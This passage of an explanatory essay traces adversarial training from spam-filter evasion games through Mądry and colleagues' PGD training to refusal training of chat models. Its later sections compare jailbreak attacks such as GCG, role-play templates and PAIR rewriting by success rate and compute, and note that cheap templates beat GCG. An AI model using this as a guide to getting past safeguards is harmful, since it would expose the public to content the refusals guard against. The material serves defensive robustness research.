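A theorem by John Danskin explains why the defender can leave the reaction out. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss on an image. If the loss is smooth enough and a single change $\delta^*$ is the worst, then

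$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

The gradient at the worst-case input is the gradient of the worst-case loss. In the linear example, if the defender raises the first weight from 2 to 2.1, the attacker can take another 0.03 off the margin. The old attack, which shifts that feature by −0.3, already does this, since $0.1\times(-0.3)=-0.03$. This fails for large changes. If the third weight goes from 0.5 to −0.5, the old attack on that feature starts to help the defender, and a real attacker would reverse it. The defender therefore has to take small steps and keep recomputing the attacks.

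This simplification depends on the attacker maximising the defender's loss. When the attacker has a separate goal, as in the Stackelberg game of Brückner and Scheffer, even a slight shift in the attacker's response can raise or lower the defender's loss, so the defender has to account for these shifts during training.

Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Mądry and colleagues discuss two failures:

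- **The loss has kinks** wherever a hidden unit switches on. They consider this harmless, since training almost never lands exactly on a kink.
- **PGD finds local peaks,** not the global maximum. They reply that a local peak is the global maximum of some smaller region, so a training step does lower the worst-case loss within that region. This leaves open what happens in the rest of the box.

Another problem arises when two changes tie for worst. Suppose raising a certain parameter by one unit adds 1 to the loss on the first change but subtracts 2 from the loss on the second. A defender who trains on the first change lowers the parameter, which raises the loss on the second. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that a step based on any one worst change lowers the worst-case loss, but their proof shows only that a step in the opposite direction would raise it, and when there is a tie,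 steps in both directions can raise it.

The evidence for the method is mainly experimental. During training, the loss on attacked images fell steadily, as it should if the steps were going in the right direction.

### What happened on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained a standard image classifier and a version with layers ten times as wide. They trained each separately on unaltered images, one-step attacks and seven-step PGD attacks. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 test images that each network classified correctly.

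| Network and training | Unaltered | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, unaltered images | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard width, one-step attacks | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard width, PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide, unaltered images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide, one-step attacks | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

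The wide network trained on one-step attacks correctly classified 95.1% of images altered by such attacks, but none of those altered by PGD attacks. It also did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, which is a warning sign. The one-step attack uses the correct class to compute the change and produces only a narrow range of changes, so a network can learn to recognise the change instead of the object, an effect known as *label leaking*. Adding a small random shift before the single step did not expose the problem, as the network still scored 95.0%.

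The 2004 filter had a similar weakness, since an attacker could get past it by adding a few more words than necessary. In both cases the defender prepared for a single predicted edit, and the good test results came from testing against exactly that edit. The predictions were wrong for different reasons. Dalvi and colleagues computed the best response correctly, but to a filter that was no longer in use, whereas one-step training uses the current network but computes a response that is far from the best one.

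Testing with the one-step attack had hidden this for some time. Goodfellow and colleagues used that attack to measure their reduction in errors from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) also used it to report 70% accuracy on MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.7$. Mądry and colleagues point out that the 70% figure cannot reflect real robustness, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square.

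PGD results also depend on the strength of the attack, though much less. The MNIST network was 93.2% accurate against PGD with 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% accurate against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Any accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true accuracy under attack, because a better search can only lower the measured figure.

### Larger networks and more data

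After PGD training, the wider CIFAR-10 network was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the standard one on unaltered images and 2 points more accurate under the 20-step attack. The gap was much larger in training, where the average loss on attacked images was 1.11 for the standard network and 0.02 for the wide one.

A robust classifier has to give the same answer throughout each image's box, so its boundary has to bend around whole boxes, not just points. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that a linear model can't stay constant near each training example and still give different examples different classes. They also needed a bigger network for their own adversarial training, and went from 240 to 1,600 units per layer.

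In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the smallest networks assigned every image to the same class after PGD training, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size. Zhou and colleagues' linear filter probably did the same with web pages when the permitted set was large. If a model is too simple to classify all the worst-case inputs correctly, sacrificing accuracy on ordinary inputs can be the easiest way to reduce the worst-case loss.

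Robustness was limited by poor generalisation to new images as well as by network size. Mądry and colleagues report that, under PGD, their wide CIFAR-10 network classified every training image correctly but fewer than half of the test images. The optimisation had therefore worked on the images used for training.

More training data helps with that, and later researchers used image generators to produce it. By 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74% accuracy on the same task, with the same $\varepsilon$ and under AutoAttack, a harder test than 20-step PGD. They still trained on attacked inputs, but used a much larger network, far more computation and a huge supply of generated images. They projected that further scaling would level off at around 90%, partly because some permitted changes make an image hard even for people to recognise.

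### Retraining until no new attack appears

PGD training throws each attack away after one use. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, proposed keeping them all. Their algorithm, RAD (retraining with adversarial examples), works with any type of classifier and any model of the attacker:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
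2. For each malicious example, compute the attacker's response to this classifier.
3. Add every response that is not yet in the training data.
4. Retrain, and repeat until there is nothing new to add.

Dalvi and colleagues stopped after one such round, with an attacker who had seen only the plain filter. RAD continues until the classifier has already been trained on every reply the attacker makes. As in the spam games, but not in min-max training, RAD's attacker edits only malicious examples and weighs looking harmless against the cost of the edit.

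Li and colleagues prove a bound on *adversarial risk*, which is the classifier's total loss, including the usual penalty on large weights, after the attacker has responded to it. If RAD stops by itself, then

$$\text{lowest possible adversarial risk}\ \le\ \text{training loss in the last round}.$$

The proof uses the last round, when the training data already contains the attacker's response to the final classifier for every malicious example. The training loss therefore includes the loss on all these responses, plus nonnegative losses on other examples, so it is at least as large as the final classifier's adversarial risk. That risk is in turn at least as large as the lowest risk any classifier could achieve. The first bound is the useful one for a defender, because it means a low training loss guarantees that this particular classifier does well under attack.

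The guarantee is that the training loss is an upper bound on the real risk, but the loss can be far above that risk because old edits stay in the data after the attacker has stopped using them. A defender who removes or down-weights some of these edits to correct for this loses the guarantee. The guarantee also requires the attacker's exact best response, which is often NP-hard to compute.

For attackers computed by local search, Li and colleagues prove a weaker version. Their search improves one feature at a time and starts again from several random points. Suppose there are $B$ malicious examples and the search misses the best edit with probability $p_L$. Then, with probability at least $1-p$, the lowest possible number of errors exceeds the training loss by no more than

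$$Bp_L+\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\log^2p-8Bp_L\log p}-\log p\Big).$$

With 100 malicious examples, a 1% chance of missing the best edit and $p=0.05$, the allowance is about 5.4 errors. Nobody knows $p_L$ for certain, but in the experiments it fell quickly as the number of restarts grew. Mądry and colleagues offer the same kind of evidence for PGD.

On the Enron emails, RAD did nearly as well as a method that minimises adversarial risk directly. That method can handle only about 30 features, while RAD ran on 2,000 and usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. RAD made logistic regression, SVMs and neural networks much more resistant to attack, both on the emails and on MNIST digits. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell little or not at all.

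Li and colleagues also tried a more realistic attacker, a model fitted to the behaviour of people who had edited ten spam and phishing emails in an earlier experiment to get them past an SVM filter. RAD still improved the filter when it used this model in place of an optimal attacker. The people were much less successful than the computed attacks, which supports the complaint that methods built on optimal attackers overestimate the danger, though people who make a living from spam may well be more persistent than experimental subjects.

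### Inheritance or rediscovery

By 2016, a method existed for training neural networks on an attacker's best responses, and the paper describing it cited the spam literature. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper did not build on that method. Their paper exists in three versions with different bibliographies.

| Earlier work cited | June 2017 | 2018 conference version | 2019 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
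| Wald and robust optimisation | yes | yes | yes |
| Min-max papers of 2015 | yes | yes | yes |
| Dalvi and colleagues (2004) | no | yes | yes |
| Globerson and Roweis (2006) | no | no | yes |
| Gradient attacks of Biggio and colleagues (2013) | no | no | yes |

The 2018 version mentions Dalvi and colleagues once, in a list of papers showing that attackers can fool classifiers. The 2019 revision by Mądry and colleagues cites the two spam-era papers when noting that the field is older than the widespread use of deep networks. Neither version presents them as a source of the method. The revision also cites the survey by Biggio and Roli, whose complaint that neural network researchers overlooked this earlier work may have prompted the additions.

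Neural network researchers had arrived at the min-max form by another route. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) wrote nearly the same objective, with a limit $c$ on the size of each change, and proved a result much like Danskin's. They took the idea from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had described adversarial training as minimising the worst-case error. Shaham and colleagues came to it through robust optimisation, the mathematics of decisions under worst-case uncertainty.

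What the 2015 papers lacked was a strong attack. Both relied on a single linear step. Huang and colleagues worked out how that step depends on the permitted set:

- If the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker moves all of them by the same amount.
- If it applies to the ordinary straight-line distance, the attacker moves each feature in proportion to its gradient.
- If it applies to the total of all changes, the attacker spends everything on the one feature with the largest gradient, much as a spammer picks the most useful word.

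They also devised an attack that computes a separate change to the input for each wrong class and uses the easiest one. It was slightly more effective than an attack based on the loss, but with ten classes it needed ten times the computation, so they did not use it in training. Robey and colleagues later developed the idea into an attack with many steps.

Stronger attacks existed by then in computer security. In 2013 two researchers reported that their best attempt to evade a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had worked on only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli say that this attack suited linear classifiers, and that it made them wonder what an attack designed for nonlinear ones could do. That question led to *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), in which the attacker follows the gradient of the classifier's score in many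 steps while keeping the total change within a limit. The method easily evaded both SVMs and neural networks. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), traces the technique to earlier work by Polina Golland on "discriminative directions", which show how a classifier tells two classes apart. But Biggio and colleagues used the attack to help designers test and choose classifiers, and did not train classifiers on the examples it produced.

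Biggio and Roli conclude that researchers on deep networks independently rediscovered iterative attacks with projected gradients. The June 2017 paper supports this conclusion by crediting PGD on neural networks to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who applied the one-step attack repeatedly in 2016. Li and colleagues, who had read both literatures, still describe the attacks in Goodfellow's training as "essentially randomly chosen", although the gradient determines them completely.

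Still, the two lines of work have some links. Laurent El Ghaoui, who trained a classifier against boxes around the data in 2003, co-wrote the textbook on robust optimisation that Mądry and colleagues cite from the first version of their paper onward. The first version also lists a 2016 thesis on robust classifiers by MohamadAli Torkamani, who had published on the subject with Daniel Lowd, co-author of the word-adding attacks on spam filters. Mądry and colleagues may also have seen papers they didn't cite.

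On this record, the min-max objective probably came from robust optimisation, which Globerson and Roweis had drawn on separately for spam, and the multi-step attack was probably a rediscovery. There is no sign that the 2004 method was a model for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' contribution was to put a strong attack inside the training loop, use a network large enough to handle it, and show that the trained network also resisted attacks not used in training.

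## Threat models and cost budgets

Mądry and colleagues showed that their CIFAR-10 network could partly withstand one attacker, who knows the whole network, wants to cause any mistake, and may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A spammer or a jailbreaker has a different goal and different limits. Before calling a model robust, a defender has to specify which attacker it is robust against. This specification, the *threat model*, covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

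| | Spam filter | Image classifier | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get spam delivered | Cause any wrong label | Get a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse to give |
| Knowledge | The filter's weights, or only its verdicts on test messages | The network's parameters and gradients | Parameters and gradients, or only the replies |
| Capability | Add or replace words in the attacker's own messages | Shift every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ | Rewrite the prompt freely and try again |

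For chat models, *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, rules out three further attacker capabilities: seeing the training data, retraining the model, and "pre-filling", or writing the opening words of the model's reply. This keeps the focus on weaknesses in the model's own behaviour. But anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can retrain it and pre-fill its replies, so the exclusions leave out some of the easiest attacks on such models.

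An attacker with a different goal may need different knowledge. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) sorted attacks into eight classes by whether the attacker influences training, wants to get bad inputs let in or good ones kept out, and targets one input or many. The attackers in the table don't influence training. One of Barreno's attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes aims to stop a victim from receiving a particular legitimate email. The attacker can't edit that email, so they have to manipulate the filter's training data. The attack succeeded 90% of the time, and it works better the more the attacker knows about the email's wording, which an ordinary spammer doesn't need to know.

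### A price or a limit

A threat model must limit the attacker's edits, since otherwise a spammer could "disguise" an advertisement by replacing it with a legitimate message. The 2004 method uses a soft cost that the attacker weighs against the gain, while min-max training sets a hard limit at the boundary of the permitted set.

In Dalvi and colleagues' tests, the spammer gained 20 from each delivered message, so it was worth adding at most about 20 words at a cost of 1 each, or 200 characters at 0.1 each. A spammer who gained only 5 per message would stop at 5 words, but a defender who had set a fixed limit of 20 added words would still be preparing for 20.

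The spammer also buys no more words than necessary. Li and Vorobeychik describe two attackers who differ on this point. One looks for the cheapest edit that gets through, and sends the original message if even that edit exceeds a budget. The 2004 spammer is this attacker with a budget equal to the gain. The other wants to look as harmless as possible and minimises

$$f(x')+c(x',x),$$

where $f$ is the filter's score and $c$ is the cost of the edit. This attacker keeps going after the message would pass, as long as each further change lowers the score by more than it costs.

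The message in the earlier example is 3.0 over the threshold, and four innocent words would lower its score by 1.6, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The thrifty attacker adds the first three and ends up 0.7 below the threshold. If each added word carries a penalty equivalent to 0.3 points of score, the other attacker also adds the fourth and ends up 1.1 below. If the penalty is 0.5, both stop at three.

### When the two correspond

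Brückner and Scheffer write the problem of their worst-case attacker both ways. With a price, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \ell_D(w\cdot x',y)-\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert x'-x\rVert^2,$$

where $\rho$ sets the price of moving the message. With a limit, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \ell_D(w\cdot x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert=r .$$

They call the price and the limit equivalent, which is right for a single message because a limit set at the distance the paying attacker chooses produces the same edit. When one price or one limit applies to many messages, the results usually differ. For example, if the defender uses the logistic loss, the filter's weights have length 1, and $\rho$ is 0.5, the paying attacker moves a spam message with score $s$ by a distance $d$ that satisfies $d=2/(1+e^{\,s-d})$.

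| Score of the spam message | Distance moved at a price of $\rho=0.5$ | Distance moved with a limit of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (firmly blocked) | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| 0 (on the threshold) | 1.69 | 1.5 |
| −3 (already delivered) | 1.99 | 1.5 |

The defender's loss is nearly flat where the filter is confidently right, so a worst-case attacker who faces a penalty for changes barely alters firmly blocked spam and mostly changes spam that already gets through. A real spammer would do the reverse. Under the same penalty, the logistic attacker, whose goal is separate from the defender's loss, lowers a score of 3 to about 1.4. Replacing the limit on changes with a penalty therefore makes the worst-case attacker less realistic in one respect.

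The two forms agree across all messages if the attacker gains equally from every reduction in score. The penalty then leads to the same distance for every message, here 2, as does a limit of 2. They also agree if the limit applies to the sum of the squared distances over all messages instead of to each message separately. The attacker would then move messages where doing so raises the loss most, and with the right total would move the three messages exactly as in the middle column.

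Brückner and Scheffer's limit requires the attacker to move the full distance. This is harmless for a linear filter, because the loss keeps rising in the direction the attacker moves. In a neural network, the point of highest loss can lie inside the permitted set, as it did for one of the two features in the made-up PGD example.

### Different edits make different training data

The lowest-cost successful edit stops just past the decision boundary, while inner maximisation generally uses the whole budget, so the resulting training examples can be far apart. For example, a linear classifier with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 might get an input right by a margin of 1.2. If the cost of an edit is the largest shift it makes to any feature, the lowest-cost way to reach the boundary is to shift all three features by about 0.34.

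| Largest permitted shift | Attacker who wants the cheapest success | Attacker who wants the highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no edit: margin 1.2, loss 0.26 | margin 0.15, loss 0.62 |
| 0.5 | margin just below 0, loss 0.69 | margin −0.55, loss 1.01 |
| 1.0 | margin just below 0, loss 0.69 | margin −2.3, loss 2.40 |

With a limit of 0.3, neither attacker can make the classifier err. The thrifty attacker therefore leaves the input unchanged, and the defender trains on the original. The attacker who wants the highest loss edits the input anyway, so the defender trains on an example that the classifier barely gets right. With a limit of 1.0, both attackers can easily cause an error. The thrifty attacker's example still sits at the decision boundary, while the other attacker's example is far on the wrong side.

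Training on the attacker's lowest-cost edits moves the decision boundary a little beyond them. The next lowest-cost edit is then just past the new boundary, so the retraining method RAD needs several rounds, and a few extra words could defeat the 2004 filter. Training on the highest-loss edits avoids this problem, but it focuses the defender most on edits that go much further than an attacker who bears their cost would go.

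For measurement, finding the lowest-cost successful edit to each message is more useful than testing at a fixed budget, because the defender doesn't have to choose a budget in advance. Suppose these edits cost 1, 2, 2 and 5 for four test messages. An attacker with a budget of 2 gets three messages through, and so does an attacker with a budget of 4. A test at a single budget gives the result for that budget only.

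### Knowledge that costs queries

The attacker of Lowd and Meek, who has to learn about the filter by sending it test messages, wants the delivered message with the lowest cost

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x^a_i|,$$

where $x^a$ is the message that would make the best sales pitch and $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$. Removing the product's name, for example, would cost more than removing most other words.

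The protection the filter gets from the attacker's missing knowledge depends on the kind of feature. If features can take any value and the filter is linear, the best edit changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and equal costs, the attacker shifts only the first feature, by 0.6. The attacker can find this feature by changing features one at a time until the filter's decision changes, and each extra digit of precision takes only a few more queries.

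Lowd and Meek's method of undoing and swapping edits works on yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs. These features look much safer because finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, as Lowd and Meek prove, but their method doesn't require the attacker to know this about every word.

Queries then become a second budget, which the attacker can trade against the first. Against the naive Bayes filter, choosing from the list of common words instead of the full dictionary cut the median number of test messages to about a tenth but raised the median number of changed words from 23 to 34. A maximum entropy filter, also linear, was easier to defeat because more of its features had large weights. With the full dictionary, defeating it took less than half as many test messages and 10 changed words instead of 23.

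Both medians for naive Bayes exceed the 20 words that a spammer's budget allowed in the 2004 tests. Under that budget, the attacker would have found a way to get the typical message past the filter but would have chosen not to use it. The two filters are not really comparable, though, because Lowd and Meek set theirs strictly enough to block 10% of legitimate mail.

*Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) gives the attacker an explicit query budget and an explicit edit budget. Queries are limited because each one requires sending a real batch of emails. If the best edit found within the query budget exceeds the edit budget, the attacker reverts to the original message.

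### The price of a synonym

All these costs depend on how the defender counts a change. Suppose a spammer replaces "money" with "cash". Lowd and Meek's cost is 2 if each word added or removed counts as 1. Dalvi and colleagues set the cost of replacing a word with a synonym at 1. Li and Vorobeychik group interchangeable words and count only the part of a change that other words in the group don't offset, so under their formula the swap has a cost of 0.

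They applied this to misspellings such as "claerance" for "clearance". On the Enron emails, evasion used much less of the attacker's budget than the ordinary count of changes suggested, and even less when the groups were larger. A defender who relies on the ordinary count therefore overestimates how many attackers will run out of budget. Treating every swap as free probably leads to the opposite error, because a message full of misspellings may sell less.

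The choice also affects how the defender should build the filter. Defenders often discard the less informative words to avoid overfitting, but this makes it easier for an attacker to switch to a word that the filter ignores. When Li and Vorobeychik simulated such attackers, the filter generally needed more words to reach its lowest error than it did without an attack. They suggest counting a group of substitutes as one feature, so that swapping words within the group has no effect.

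### Whose inputs change

Spammers can edit only their own messages, so most of the spam models let the attacker change only spam. Min-max training of image classifiers changes training images of every class. That is reasonable when an attacker might want any class mislabelled, such as a cat as a dog or a dog as a cat. In a spam filter, changing the legitimate messages as well can make an easy classification problem impossible.

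Suppose all legitimate messages score −1 or less, all spam scores 1 or more, and an attacker can shift a score by up to 1.5. If only spam moves, it still scores at least −0.5, so a threshold of −0.75 separates the two classes perfectly. If the defender assumes that legitimate messages move too, they could score as high as 0.5, and no threshold would classify every message correctly. The defender then gives up some accuracy to guard against legitimate senders trying to get their own mail marked as spam, which they have little reason to do.

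Brückner and Scheffer note that some legitimate senders do adapt, such as newsletter publishers who try not to set off filters. These senders' edits help the filter, whereas the worst-case edits used in image training, if applied to email, would make a legitimate message look more like spam.

A chat model is more like the spam filter in this respect. People disguise harmful requests, and a user with a legitimate question has no reason to make it look harmful. A user who was wrongly refused may rephrase the question, but that makes it look more harmless, as with the newsletter.

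### Do pixel limits describe a real attacker?

The usual threat model for images, in which every pixel may change slightly, is convenient but doesn't obviously correspond to anyone's situation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study a threat model as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker it applies to. The example may be hypothetical and roughly outlined, but the paper calls an honest attempt "the bare minimum".

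Around 2005, spammers added random noise to their picture messages. The noise had to leave the text readable to people, but it could be visible. A limit of 8 steps per colour value would rule out much of the noise they added. The limit also gives the attacker exact control over every pixel, which someone holding a printed picture up to a camera doesn't have.

A second criticism starts from the object that the attacker has to deliver. A classifier sees a list of features, but the attacker needs a working program, a readable message or a picture. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) brings together four constraints on such objects that earlier work had mentioned only here and there:

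- **Available transformations.** The attacker needs an automatic way to make the change. A spammer can insert a word, but can't insert a third of a word, as Brückner and Scheffer's model allows.
- **Preserved semantics.** The changed object must still do its job, as checked by a set of automated tests. An altered malicious program, for instance, has to run and still do its damage.
- **Plausibility.** A person who inspects the object must believe that it is an ordinary one. This is a matter of judgement and harder to test automatically.
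- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive whatever happens before the object reaches the classifier. If a filter corrects spelling first, "claerance" no longer helps the spammer.

Pixel limits handle the first two constraints well. Any list of permitted colour values is a valid picture once the attacker rounds them to whole steps, and a small enough change leaves the subject recognisable. The picture also stays plausible if nobody can see the change. Preprocessing is less certain, because compressing or resizing a picture can undo a precise pattern of tiny shifts. For programs and documents, the limit fails the first constraint, since an arbitrary small change to a feature list may not correspond to any file. The spam models have a similar weakness because, as Li and Vorobeychik point out, much of the earlier work on evasion also measured cost as a distance between feature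 lists.

The best argument for pixel limits is that they give researchers a measurable first step. The defender knows the correct label of every changed image without having to relabel it, PGD can easily enforce the limit, and laboratories can compare results on the same task. If a network fails the test because small shifts fool it, then any wider set of edits that contains those shifts will fool it too.

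Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because the attacker may use edits outside the set. Labels are not always reliable even inside the set, since some changes permitted at the usual CIFAR-10 limit make an image hard for people to recognise. Pixel limits are therefore a reasonable way to compare training methods, but a poor basis for telling a customer that a product is secure.

### What a jailbreaker spends

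Text has no equivalent of a slight change to every pixel. Changing one token, a word or word fragment that a language model reads as a unit, can reverse the meaning of a request or leave it intact. A limit on the number of tokens is easy to state but barely narrows the search. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a widely used attack, appends 20 tokens to a harmful request and uses gradients to improve them one at a time. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{89}$ possible endings.

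A threat model can also require the attacker's text to be fluent. The endings GCG finds are often gibberish, and a defender can screen out prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. Xu and colleagues list such a filter among the existing defences. It rules out some token sequences but doesn't stop attacks written in ordinary prose, such as role play or persuasion.

With images, a small limit on pixel changes is meant to guarantee in advance that the picture still shows the same thing. A jailbreaker may rewrite a request beyond recognition, so researchers check afterwards whether the answer serves the original purpose. In the definition of Xu and colleagues, a judge, usually another language model, compares the answer with the original harmful request rather than the disguised prompt, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising a request so thoroughly that the model gives a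 harmless answer. (Their later formula for the success rate uses the disguised prompt instead, apparently by mistake.)

Most evaluations don't weigh an attack's success against the resources it used. Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier surveys and benchmarks, and 20 of them judged attacks by success rate alone. Xu and colleagues propose also reporting the time taken and the tokens processed by the target and by any model that helps the attacker. Token counts give a fair estimate of the bill when the attacker pays by the token. But a large model uses far more compute per token than a small one, and elapsed time depends on the hardware.

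Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure computation instead. They borrow the idea of a *work factor*, the effort needed to break a system, from computer security. Reading or writing $L$ tokens with a model of $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ arithmetic operations, and computing a gradient takes about $4NL$ more. They think defenders should aim to make attacks too computationally demanding for realistic attackers, even if some attacks remain possible.

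They compared GCG with two attacks that need less compute. One wraps the request in a randomly chosen template, such as a role-play scene, and the other has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal. The table gives the results for the final version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Attack | Trillions of operations to reach a 50% success rate | Success rate within ten steps |
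|---|---|---|
| Templates | 25.7 | 90% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 72.4 | 79% |
| GCG | 503.6 | 54% |

GCG needs about 20 times as much computation as the templates and succeeds less often. An attacker trying to save computation would use the templates, so a defence that stops only GCG hardly increases the computation needed for a jailbreak. Two versions of another open model, Qwen3-4B, show the same problem. Extra safety training increased the computation needed for the rewriting attack from 31.3 to 44.8, but for the templates only from 21.2 to 24.5. It also made the model more vulnerable to GCG, which did not reach 50% success within ten steps against the original but did against the version with extra training, where it needed 189.0.

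The computation needed to attack a model is an awkward measure for comparing the resistance of models of different sizes. GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version, the largest and smallest that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested. Each pass through the larger model takes 14 times as much computation, so most of that increase would have occurred even if the attack had succeeded on both models after the same number of steps.

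The financial cost is also small. Running GCG on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or roughly one to three minutes per request, so the price of computation will deter almost nobody from attacking open models of this size.

A provider can't see computation that happens on the attacker's own machine, but it can see calls to its model. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, therefore count calls, since each gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and step in. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

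$$1-0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of calls after the first and $N$ is the largest number allowed. An attack that succeeds on its first call keeps the full score of 1, and one that uses up its allowance gets 0.8.

Their results show a problem with this formula. They allowed GCG 250 steps but allowed PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt, only 20. PAIR's success rates on the three models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and its discounted scores were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each discounted score is exactly four-fifths of the success rate, so every success must have received the maximum penalty, and for PAIR the new score adds no information to the old one. Menon and Cheng suggest that a step of PAIR costs more than a step of GCG. The simpler explanation is that PAIR ran for all 20 steps each time. GCG lost only 15 to 16% of its score, although the figures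 imply that its successes typically took around 220 steps. The formula measures each attack against its own allowance, so it can penalize 20 steps of PAIR more than 220 steps of GCG.

The argument about detection doesn't fit GCG well either. GCG needs gradients, so the attacker runs it on a private copy of the model, where no provider is watching, and can then try the finished ending on someone else's model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with a different model as the target, the attack succeeded on only 15% of requests, but the provider could see almost none of the work. Menon and Cheng acknowledge that they did not test any detection system, ran each attack only once per request, and ignored how harmful the answers were.

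Calls and computation thus measure different obstacles, and a provider that offers its model only through a monitored service has more reason to care about calls. Neither proposal includes the attacker's gain, the other half of the 2004 calculation. Ehghaghi and colleagues write that a weakness matters only if its value to the attacker justifies the cost of exploiting it, but they measure only the cost. The closest attempt that Menon and Cheng cite is a 2026 proposal by Chen and colleagues. *Expected Harm* weights the severity of a harmful answer by how likely someone is to act on it, and estimates that likelihood from the cost of carrying out the act. This measures the danger to the public, but an attacker's profit from the same answer may be much larger or much smaller.

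## Refusal training in language models as a min-max problem

The simplest form of refusal training uses a fixed set of prompts. Developers collect harmful requests and known jailbreaks, pair them with refusals or other safe replies, and adjust the model's parameters until it replies that way. The prompts don't adapt as the model changes, so there is no inner maximisation. The developer is much like a mail provider who retrains a filter on last month's spam. A model can therefore refuse plain harmful requests reliably and still answer disguised ones. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this gap again in their survey and tests of recent models.

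Refusal training becomes a min-max problem when the developer also searches, during training, for prompts that defeat the current version of the model.

### The formula term by term

Each term in the objective of Mądry and colleagues has a counterpart in a chat model.

| Term | Image classifier | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | A photograph | A harmful request |
| Permitted change | A small shift in each colour value | A rewording that asks for the same thing, or a shift in the model's internal numbers |
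| Correct output $y$ | The class of the object | A refusal or a safe answer |
| Loss $L$ | Cross-entropy | A judge's score for how harmful the reply is |

For rewordings, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\,J(x,r)\Big],$$

where $S(x)$ contains the permitted rewordings of $x$, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')$ is the model's probability distribution over replies $r$ to the prompt $x'$. The judge's score $J(x,r)$ measures how far the reply fulfils the original request. The formula has one more average than the version for images because a chat model picks its words at random and can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

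As it stands, the objective has a useless solution, which is to refuse everything. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) contains a proof that this is an equilibrium if the game consists only of malicious conversations. An image classifier can't escape in this way, because its training data include every class. Developers therefore add legitimate requests. In Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the defender maximises

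$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\,[1-A]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{legitimate}}\,[H],$$

where $A$ and $H$ are a judge's scores between 0 and 1 for harm and helpfulness. A model that refuses everything gets 1, and a perfect model gets 2.

### Where the analogy strains

Text has no equivalent of a slight pixel change, so the inner step can't apply PGD to it directly. The attacker has to swap whole words, perturb something other than the text, or learn to write prompts by trial and error.

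A limit on the number of changed words would not define the right permitted set either, because changing a few words can make a harmful request legitimate. One common training set, for example, pairs a harmful request for a program that deletes government files with a legitimate request for one that reads public files. Developers therefore define the set by intent instead of distance, and usually need a second judge to decide whether a rewording belongs to it.

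Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, define the permitted set as all combinations of $k$ disguising skills, such as role play, metaphor or translation. The defender can afford to guard against $c$ pairs of harmful aim and combination. If guarding against one combination gives no protection against any other, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

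$$1-\frac{c}{N_k}\,p_{\max},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of combinations and $p_{\max}$ is the share of attacks with the most common aim. With 20 skills, $c=20$ and $p_{\max}=0.5$, an attacker who uses one skill at a time succeeds in 50% of cases. An attacker who combines three has 1,140 combinations to choose from and succeeds in 99%. The assumption of no transfer is too pessimistic, since models trained on some disguises do resist others, and Wu and colleagues note that heavily disguised requests tend to get less useful answers. Still, the example shows how fast a permitted set made of combinations can outgrow the defender's resources.

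### A judge instead of a label

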